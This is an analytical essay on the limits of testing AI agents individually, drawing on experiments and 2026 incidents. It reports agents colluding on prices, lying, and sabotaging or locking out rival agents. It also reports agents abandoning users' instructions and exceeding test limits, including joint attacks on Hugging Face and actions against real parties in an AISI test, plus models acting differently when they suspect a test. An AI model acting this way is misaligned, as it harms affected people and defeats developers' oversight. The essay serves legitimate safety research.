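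Testing one model at a time covers some of what other agents could do, because a language model receives another agent's message as text, and a red team can write any text. A model that no message could make misbehave would pass the stricter test that Franco and Gershenson's receiver fails.

A red team can try only a small share of the possible messages, though. Suppose an agent behaves dangerously only when it receives one particular six-digit number. A tester who tries a thousand numbers at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Agents that exchange a million random numbers have a 63% chance. Real red teams search far more cleverly, but deployed agents may exchange far more messages than a red team can write, and some of those agents may search cleverly too.

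Red teams also tend to imitate attackers, but other agents can be a bad influence without attacking anyone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board in the 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson reports that one agent decided to continue partly because its peers were taking part. An agent that ignores hidden instructions from a stranger might still follow the example of its peers. Testers can check for this by writing fake messages from peers, but only if they think of it.

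Even a good test of how one agent responds to its peers doesn't show how far a behaviour will spread. Suppose 5% of agents adopt a forbidden shortcut after another agent tells them about it. Testers can measure this rate by sending a fake message to one agent at a time. But the spread also depends on how many others each adopter tells, which depends on the design of the group. If each adopter tells ten others, an average of 0.5 of them adopt the shortcut, and it usually dies out after one or two agents. If each tells 30, an average of 1.5 adopt it, and it can spread through much of the group. As in a power-grid cascade, the outcome depends on the average number of further failures that each failure causes.

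The 5% may also change as the shortcut spreads. An agent that usually ignores one colleague might follow ten. When agents converse, each reply depends on the one before, so replaying a recorded conversation doesn't show how the other agents would have reacted to the model being tested. Tests of trading programs on recorded prices have the same flaw.

### A million copies and 3,000 clean runs

Testers often run the same test many times and report how often the model fails. To apply the result to deployed copies, they usually treat every run as an independent trial. If each run fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is

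(1 − p)^n

Suppose a model completes 3,000 runs without a failure. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which so clean a result would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the limit is about 0.1% per run.

Now suppose a developer deploys a million copies that each do one run per hour, with a true failure rate of 0.1%. If the copies fail independently, about 1,000 fail every hour, almost always between 900 and 1,100. The developer would soon notice and could start working on a fix. If all the copies instead fail in response to a shared trigger that appears in one hour out of a thousand, nothing goes wrong for about six weeks on average, and then all million fail at once. As in the example of a hundred systems, the average failure rate is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use the 0.1% limit to tell them apart.

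If failures share a trigger, even the 0.1% may be far too low. All the runs in a test might use the same websites and files, and the same day's news. If a trigger makes every run in a setting fail, a hundred clean runs in that setting provide no more evidence about the trigger than one, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many separate settings the testers tried.

| Separate settings among 3,000 clean runs | 95% upper limit on the chance that a setting contains the trigger |
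|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 95% |

These limits assume that the tested settings are a random sample of those the model will meet after release. But tests before release can't include web pages that people write later.

A record with no failures also gives testers no evidence about whether failures cluster. If 30 runs had failed, they could check whether the failures came from one setting or from many.

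Anderson suggests that a shared trigger might come from one company's code or a popular website, where many agents could encounter it and all misbehave. Copies that never exchange a message could fail together in this way, so such a failure isn't clearly a case of miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Anderson believes that developers and outside evaluators underestimate this risk, though he finds Anthropic's assessments of present risks broadly reasonable.

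Test runs can also all look like tests to the model, whereas deployment does not. For the November card, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator examined signs of the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, 3,000 runs could all be clean for that reason, which would not apply after release.

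Sometimes one test run affects another. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of a test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) by the UK's AI Security Institute. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be roughly 11% to 35%. But Anderson reports that copies of the model coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. Some of the nine might not have gone as far without the others, so the interval is hard to interpret.

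The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Isolating the runs makes them closer to independent trials but less like deployment, where copies may be able to find and help one another. A failure rate measured in isolated runs may not hold for copies that can interact.

### Why developers still test one model at a time

A developer can repeat a test of one model under nearly the same conditions and compare versions. In the September card, for example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5. In a group test, a different result could come from the new model or from any of the other agents. Those agents may belong to other companies, which can update them at any time.

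Testing one model at a time also makes it clearer who must fix a problem. If a model fails a test, its developer can retrain it, restrict it or delay its release. This is a good reason to keep per-model tests, but nobody is clearly responsible for harms that arise only in combination, because each company can blame the other when their agents cause harm together.

In some areas, a single agent's abilities may be a fair guide to a group's. Anderson cites an Anthropic result in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents that processed the same amount of text. If that held in general, testers could estimate what a group can do by giving one agent a larger budget. Anderson doubts that it holds for real attacks, where agents working in parallel can do more before anyone responds. The BrowseComp result also favoured agents working together, but it doesn't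 show how a single agent would have done with the same total budget.

Testing one agent can sometimes reveal the behaviour that testers fear in a group. For example, they could email a pricing agent as a made-up rival and propose a common price, to see whether it would join a cartel. If it accepts, they have found a problem without building a market. They learn less if it refuses, because it might still agree after losing sales for a month, or might propose a cartel itself. Anderson accepts that single-agent tests might in theory reveal the same worrying behaviour, but argues that they can't show how a larger group would develop.

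Work on a single model can also fix a problem that a group test reveals. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude lied to others and formed illegal cartels. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When the company left that training and some business-specific training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

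## What happens when agents tested alone are put together?

Groups of AI agents sometimes behave worse than a single agent built on the same model. In experiments, agents in groups have written less ethical business plans, sabotaged one another's work and wasted shared budgets. In two incidents in July 2026, agents that testers expected to work separately found one another's messages during attacks on real organisations. But some groups did as well as a single agent, and newer models have closed some of the gaps.

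### One agent against an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with "AI organisations", in which several agents have different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common goal. In each comparison, the same model powered both.

The researchers designed 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer conflicted with ethical behaviour. In ten, a consultancy had to write a plan for a client. These tasks drew on real cases in which US agencies had acted against companies or individuals, for example over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the other two, a software team had to write a program. One program recommended news stories, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction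 to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The consultancy's agents emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final plan. The single agent received a list of the same kinds of roles and had to imagine a discussion among them, so role-play alone is unlikely to explain any difference. Seven AI models then graded each plan from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The software tasks needed no graders because the researchers could run each program and count the false stories or missed sepsis cases.

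With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business value and worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher on average. Single agents refused more often, and refusals get very high ethics scores. Removing all refusals reduced the gap to 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about 22% of the original gap.

In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans. Its most profitable customers were often poor households or members of certain minorities, who paid more in late fees and refinanced more often. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. An organisation of agents proposed focusing on areas where households earned less than $45,000, and scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value. Some of its agents had raised ethical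 concerns, but these led only to advice on keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

AI graders might simply reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the plans. The raters didn't know which system had written each plan, and judged what would happen if a company followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38 on average. The AI graders gave the same plans 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each plan, so we don't know how much raters would have agreed, but their ratings are still good evidence that AI grading alone doesn't explain the gap.

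### How the ethical concerns got lost

The agents' messages and reasoning suggest that dividing the work was part of the problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed to the plan without considering them. A single agent working alone handled the whole task and always reasoned about ethics.

In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation saying that the program should limit misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked the stories most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 88% of the top 50 stories were false, compared with 20% for the single agent's program, though the top 50 also attracted more views (4.1 million against 2.7 million). According to Shen and colleagues, neither agent could see the other's work, so neither could catch the contradiction. This is mainly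 a harm from joint actions, one of the four kinds of dependence that a separated model can omit.

The agents also adapted to one another. When some refused to help with a consultancy plan, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A refusal would have ended the task if the agent had been working alone, but here it only removed that agent from the discussion.

Suppose each agent refuses a harmful task half the time, independently of the others, and otherwise completes it. If any one refusal stops a group of five, the group completes the task only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). If the others can work around a refusal, the group fails only when all five refuse, so it completes the task about 97% of the time. Testing one agent alone would find the same 50% refusal rate in both cases.

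Review by other agents didn't solve the problem. The software team's agents had to approve one another's work, but they tended to run the existing tests and accept it. In one case, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues also write that simple remedies based on review failed to close the gap, but they give no figures, so their result is weak evidence against more careful review.

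### Does a better model close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher the single agent's ethics score was on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy plans | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the ethical gap between single agents and organisations in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, it made both more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. Even in the consultancy tasks, organisations using Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote very unethical plans, in scenarios about a car factory and an election.

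Of the three other models, Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had small ones. The small gaps don't show that good behaviour carries over from a single agent to a group. Single GPT-4.1 agents also scored poorly on ethics, which left little room for organisations to do worse. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their organisations worked badly.

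The organisation's structure seems to matter less than the model. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different roles and patterns of communication, and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on structure.

They claim only that, in some realistic situations, a model follows its developer's published rules when working alone but not in an organisation. They don't claim that this happens with every model, or that their scores measure ethics in general. All five models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the experiment provides measured counterexamples to the assumption that a group of well-behaved agents will behave well.

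### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents can also cause trouble by thinking too much alike. In Anthropic's experiments, published in August 2026, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate line of work the same name. They could have done so without influencing one another, because their shared model and instructions were a common cause. The matching names did little damage in this case.

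A shared habit did far more damage when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. One agent asking that often might get its jobs done sooner and cause no trouble. The shared habit was a common cause of the agents' behavior, but the harm came from their combined requests.

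Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different instructions and run on different models. But different models share many errors, so using several companies' models may help less than one would hope.

Anthropic also tested whether agents would compete on price. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and sold it, each trying to maximise its own profits. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

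Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to retaliate. Suppose n sellers each pay 10 for a product, charge 14 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns 400/n per round. A seller who undercuts the rest by a penny wins every customer and earns almost 400, but earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10. If the seller discounts future profits by a factor of γ per round, keeping the high price pays when

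(400/n) / (1 − γ) ≥ 400, or γ ≥ 1 − 1/n

γ must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and at least 0.875 with eight. The sellers adapt to one another because each seller's best price depends on how the others will respond. Preventing them from exchanging messages doesn't make them independent if each can still see the others' prices.

Matching prices don't prove collusion, because fierce competitors would also end up charging the same price, close to wholesale cost. Anthropic calls the result collusion but doesn't say how far above wholesale cost the matched prices were. The agreements on minimum prices are stronger evidence.

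### Agents with conflicting instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about each other. Researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

Agents from every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. Some locked the others out of the shared computer. Rewriting a program is an ordinary job, so a test of one agent would not have revealed this fight. They fought because each agent treated the others' attempts to finish their work as attacks and retaliated. As in the off-switch game, an agent's behaviour depended on what it expected from the others.

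Newer models were much better at ending the conflict. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

The truce rate leaves out some of the harm. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In one of these, the winner had looked for rules that seemed neutral but favoured its own language. The truce ended the sabotage, but two of the three users had lost without any say in the decision.

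### One agent per user, or one for everyone?

People who share a budget or a calendar may each send their own agent to manage it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served every user, across five models and 77 scenarios. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers had to get changes into a shared codebase before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table compares the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could send messages.

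| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible job value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Codebase: share of the best possible release value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

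In these scenarios, each job uses up resources that another user needs, so the value of doing it depends on what the others do. A coordinator can compare all the requests, but the separate agents had no built-in common goal and often failed to put the most valuable work first. The losses came from their combined use of a scarce resource.

The agents also did less in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted in the computing task fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. On average, 2.6 agents acted in the smaller teams and 1.6 in the larger ones. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain all of the drop.

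Whether communication helped depended on the task. When Paliskara and colleagues removed the message channel from the computing task, the Opus 5 team's score fell from 30% to 7%. But in the clinic, silent teams did at least as well as talking teams with four of the five models. In the episodes that both ran, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and talking teams 69.5%. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes, so they weren't fully cut off from one another.

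A fourth set of scenarios involved group orders and bookings, such as a shared food order in which one person wanted only a side dish. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the talking teams. In 94–99% of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But that agent had the message in its visible text at that moment in only 47–67% of these episodes. When the platform blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, they honoured the request in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the episodes without this block. Much of this failure therefore seems to have come from how the platform delivered messages.

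Better instructions also helped. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish booking before ending a call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's rate was 84.3% without those instructions. In the computing task, adding an agent to lead the team improved scores at every team size. Some teams nearly matched their coordinators even without such help. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, a team using GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 89.6% of the time and its coordinator 89.9%.

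The researchers designed these scenarios to make users compete, so they are poor evidence about how often teams fail in ordinary use. The remedies may also be hard to apply outside an experiment. Agents from several companies may have no common leader, and their users may not want one coordinator to see all their requests.

### Pooling facts and searching for flaws

A group can fail even when its members together have all the facts they need. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were spread among individual agents. After a discussion, each agent voted.

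Groups using Mythos 5, the most capable model, chose the better option about 85% of the time in 400 episodes. Groups using the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups failed because agents either didn't share what only they knew or went along with the apparent consensus. This is another case of agents adapting to one another.

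Anthropic gave 45 agents built on Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents that worked separately found 21.

Much of the difference came from how much the agents searched and where. The group processed 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents. The group also found more flaws per million tokens, about ten compared with about three. But Anthropic had told the separate agents to look only in each project's core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

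The comparison therefore doesn't show that talking made the agents better at finding flaws in the same code, though it does show that a group can be useful when one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. The group's agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so using both methods would find more flaws than using either alone.

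### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers put agents together deliberately in the experiments, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate during a test of their hacking ability, and then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them ran on a research model that the company didn't plan to release. The agents were looking for ways to pass their tests, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

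Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, but all could install software from the same internal service. OpenAI's technical report adds that many agents shared a login for this service by design. In May, agents in training began leaving notes there for one another. OpenAI took the service offline in early July after agents caused an outage, and the rebuilt service no longer contained the notes. Within days, agents created a new message board.

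METR counted about 1,200 agents that used this board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. That is a failure rate of at most a few per cent across all the agents launched. But of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

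All four kinds of dependence contributed. One common cause was a set of 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents also shared a history, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed.

Bad behaviour then spread from agent to agent. One agent had paused because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The agents also achieved more together, by dividing up the work and using one another's discoveries. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the same milestones, even with much more time. The agents adapted to the group too. Some stopped working on their own tasks, and even risked failing them, to gather information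 for the others.

Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and others argued against particular tactics. Anderson wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to stop the group, but OpenAI reported the same day that some agents tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running. In OpenAI's later tests using the same kind of evaluation, a model was in some cases over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

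The 90% figure also overstates how easily an ordinary agent would follow its peers. Anderson points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents' own reasoning is good evidence that some of them influenced others, but because there was no comparison group of similar agents without a board, nobody can tell how many would have attacked Hugging Face anyway. METR's counts are also somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

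OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training that taught agents to work together on shared tasks. The communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. If OpenAI is right, training agents to cooperate when asked can also lead them to cooperate when their developers want them to work alone.

### Test runs that left messages for later ones

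On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller case of unplanned cooperation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

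The runs used separate virtual machines, but all had access to the open internet. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and explained how they could use accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used those accounts and files, so behaviour spread between agents through the internet. The agents also shared causes of failure, since many ran on the same model and all faced versions of the same challenge.

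The count of 19 actions overstates the number of separate failures, because AISI traced most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The share of Mythos 5 runs with such actions, 9 out of 43 (21%), has a similar problem. Suppose three of those nine agents would have gone out of bounds on their own, and the other six did so only because of what earlier agents had left behind. The rate for fully isolated runs would then be 3 out of 43, or 7%.

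As in the OpenAI case, the test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI isn't certain when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world.

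## When is studying the parts separately good enough, and how can one check?

Studying the parts separately is good enough if they barely affect one another and the decision depends on average results, or if the owner could bear the worst that all the parts could do together. It can mislead when rare, large losses matter and the parts share causes of failure, influence one another or draw on the same limited resource. Six checks can help an analyst tell these situations apart, though nobody has established cut-off values for AI agents.

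### The case for one part at a time

In early 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo published *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Ngo thought interactions among AGIs deserved more research, but he had seen "little compelling explanation" of how interactions among many aligned AIs (AIs that do what their users want) could be catastrophic.

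Ngo was commenting on an argument by another researcher, Andrew Critch. Critch thought people might fail to coordinate the safe use of powerful AI systems even if every system served its own user faithfully, and he offered the 2010 flash crash as an analogy. One reader was surprised by this choice and suggested the times nuclear-armed states came close to destroying one another. That example fits better because share prices soon recovered from the flash crash, whereas a nuclear war would have been a catastrophe, and governments could have started one unintentionally while each tried to protect its own people.

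Critch also argued, in a passage quoted on an Oregon State University mailing list, that AI could create many new processes that, like wars and economies, continue regardless of which agents take part. This describes a kind of danger but not the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, so it only partly answers Ngo.

Another reader agreed that groups of AIs raise problems, but thought these belonged to AI governance. On this view, alignment research should concentrate on making sure an AI system isn't working against its user. Ngo replied that someone could be confident about one system without being confident about a thousand copies working together. He expected AGIs to operate as collectives, but didn't yet believe this should significantly change alignment research.

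Later evidence has weakened Ngo's objection without refuting it. Groups of agents have behaved worse than single agents in experiments, and hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together. But OpenAI had reduced those agents' safeguards, so they weren't the aligned AIs that Ngo had in mind. The attack also wasn't a catastrophe. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) still described research on such risks as just beginning, and relied partly on invented scenarios to identify them.

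There are also practical reasons to study one part at a time. Joint testing may never be complete, because testers can't try every combination of agents. Each combination also needs several runs, because agents don't always behave the same way. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that joint testing can require a prohibitive amount of computing.

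A model that includes everything may also predict very little. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a simulation becomes harder to match to a particular deployment as it grows more complex. With 200 agents, there are 39,800 possible influences of one agent on another. Many estimates of those influences could fit a few months of records equally well but give different predictions.

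Finally, a faulty part is often a bigger problem than the way the parts interact. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites a study by Barrak of teams in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The report also cites a study by Cemri and colleagues that traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. The other two thirds weren't necessarily the fault of any one agent, but improving the planner might still help more than modelling the whole team better.

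Suppose a company loses $90,000 a year to faults that single-agent tests could reveal and $10,000 to interactions between agents. Halving the losses from faults would save $45,000, while removing every harmful interaction would save only $10,000. Interactions could become the priority if they also had a small chance of destroying the company.

### Perrow and the high-reliability organisations

Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that studying components can't rule out accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. In a system with linear interactions, such as a dam, operators can usually see how one fault leads to the next. In a complex system, faults can combine in ways nobody planned for. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to fix problems. Perrow thought systems that were both complex and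 tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants, would eventually have serious accidents however hard people tried to prevent them.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps couldn't deliver water because someone had left valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. An engineer could have listed each fault beforehand without foreseeing how they would mislead the operators together.

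Research on high-reliability organisations offered a more hopeful view. In a 1987 study of US Navy aircraft carriers, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described crews that ran dangerous operations with few serious accidents. The crews trained constantly and checked one another's work, and even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations. If these researchers are right, good organisation can offset much of the danger in a system's structure.

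The dispute is hard to settle. Perrow expected accidents to be rare, so a long safe record doesn't refute him, and the other side can explain an accident by saying that the organisation wasn't reliable enough. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near-accidents and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Air traffic control is weaker evidence against Perrow than it seems if Dulac and colleagues are right that its designers made it safe by reducing coupling.

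The carriers' methods may be harder to use with AI agents. Crews had years to learn how their equipment behaved, but developers can replace an agent's model every few months. Agents can also act faster than people can intervene. Some of the methods could still help. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend giving human reviewers the authority to stop agents and planting known mistakes to measure how many the reviewers catch.

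### Six checks

Perrow placed systems on his scales largely by judgement. An analyst can be more precise by asking narrower questions and measuring something for each.

| Question | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the parts share a common cause of failure? | How often they fail together, compared with the product of their separate failure rates | Two invoice checkers each miss 10% of forgeries. If both miss the same 6%, their failures are far from independent, which would give 1% |
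| Does one failure make another more likely? | The average number of further failures that a planted failure directly causes | Testers plant 50 errors, and other agents copy them 20 times, an average of 0.4 |
| Does harm depend on a joint threshold? | The smallest number of parts that can cause the harm together | A lift can carry ten robots but not eleven |
| Do the parts adapt to one another? | How an agent's behaviour differs between recorded partners and live ones | A seller's agent undercuts recorded rivals but matches the prices of live ones |
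| How much spare margin is there? | The gap between normal load and the limit, and the time available to recover | A warehouse is 80% full and filling by 5 percentage points a day, so staff have four days |
| Does the decision depend on the average or the tail? | The worst plausible joint loss, compared with what the owner can bear | A courier can survive 100 late parcels a month, but not a month with no deliveries |

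An analyst can often estimate the worst loss and the spare margin without running the agents together, so it usually makes sense to start there. If the owner could bear the worst joint loss, the analyst may not need to measure how closely the agents' failures are linked.

### Two hundred purchasing agents

Suppose a chain of 200 pharmacies gives each shop a purchasing agent, and all the agents run on the same model. Each shop needs 50 boxes of a medicine a day, at $20 a box. Half the agents normally buy from supplier A and half from supplier B, and each supplier can deliver 6,000 boxes a day. The agents keep shared notes about the suppliers.

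In tests of one agent at a time, an agent places a mistaken order on 1% of days, at an average cost of $500. With 200 agents, the company should expect to lose 200 × 0.01 × $500, or $1,000 a day. A common cause wouldn't change this average. But if each mistake leads to an average of 0.4 more through the shared notes, each initial mistake results in an average of 1 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.67, mistakes in total, and the expected loss rises to about $1,670 a day. The company can still add up the agents' expected losses when failures spread, but it has to use their failure rate in the group.

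To look for common causes, the company can turn off the notes and count the mistaken orders each day. If the mistakes are independent, the count will average 2, with a variance of about 2. A variance of 20 would be strong evidence of a common cause, even though the correlation between any two agents' mistakes would be less than 0.05. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest giving all the agents the same test cases, including unfamiliar ones, and checking whether they make the same mistakes. They caution against relying on how similar the answers look, because two agents can express the same mistaken idea in different words.

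Supplier A can also be overloaded if too many shops switch to it on the same day. It normally has 1,000 boxes to spare, enough for 20 more shops. Suppose A's own customers stay and each of B's 100 customers switches to A on 5% of days. If they switch independently, the chance that more than 20 switch on the same day is about one in 50 million. If they all switch in response to the same discount, A is overloaded one day in 20.

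The agents and suppliers may also adapt to one another. Reid and colleagues describe how a small price cut could draw many buying agents to one seller. If that seller then raises its price, the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. In the pharmacy example, all 200 agents might order from A one day and B the next. The favoured supplier would receive orders for 10,000 boxes and deliver only 6,000, although the two suppliers together could deliver 12,000.

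If the favoured supplier shared out its boxes in proportion to the orders, each shop would get 30 of the 50 it needed. One agent could get almost all of its 50 by ordering 83, but if every agent did the same, each would still get only 30. A developer who tested one agent against recorded deliveries could easily conclude that ordering more solves the problem.

If each shop keeps two days' stock, or 100 boxes, a daily shortfall of 20 boxes would empty its shelves after five days. That may be long enough for staff to notice the shortfall and assign the shops to suppliers by hand.

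For medicine shortages, the decision depends on rare, extreme outcomes. Customers can go to another pharmacy when one runs out, but not when all 200 do. The company needs to analyse the agents together to estimate the risk of a chain-wide shortage.

Separate analysis is enough for some of the company's other questions. If every agent always obeys a spending limit of $2,000 a day, the chain can't spend more than $400,000 a day, however the agents influence one another. But the test must cover changes to the limit. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer who lowers an agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new one. Separate analysis can also estimate the average cost of mistaken orders, as long as the company turns off the shared notes.

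### Ways to test the parts together

An analyst who doesn't know how strongly failures are correlated can repeat the calculation with several assumptions. If shared discounts cause 1% of the switching by B's customers, they overload A about one day in 2,000. If they cause 10%, they overload A about one day in 200. If the company would buy extra stock in either case, it doesn't need to know which figure is right. If one day in 2,000 would be acceptable but one in 200 would not, it should find out how often its agents switch together.

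In a stress test with a common shock, the analyst assumes that the shock happens and works out what follows. The company could offer all 200 simulated agents the same discount and see how long the shops' stocks last. The analyst doesn't need to know how likely the discount is, and won't learn that from the test. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures by deliberately disturbing the system rather than running it repeatedly in normal conditions. A shock that happens once in 1,000 days has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 simulated days, but a tester can make it happen on the first day.

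The same report recommends testing groups of agents in four stages, so that early failures do little damage:

1. Testers run simplified simulations to learn how the agents interact.
2. They test the agents with realistic constraints in an isolated environment.
3. They run a small pilot in the real world, with extra safeguards and human supervision.
4. They deploy the whole system and keep monitoring it.

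If the results of two stages disagree, the testers should find out why before they continue. They should also test the agents with the instructions and tools they will have after release, since a small change to either can alter how the group behaves.

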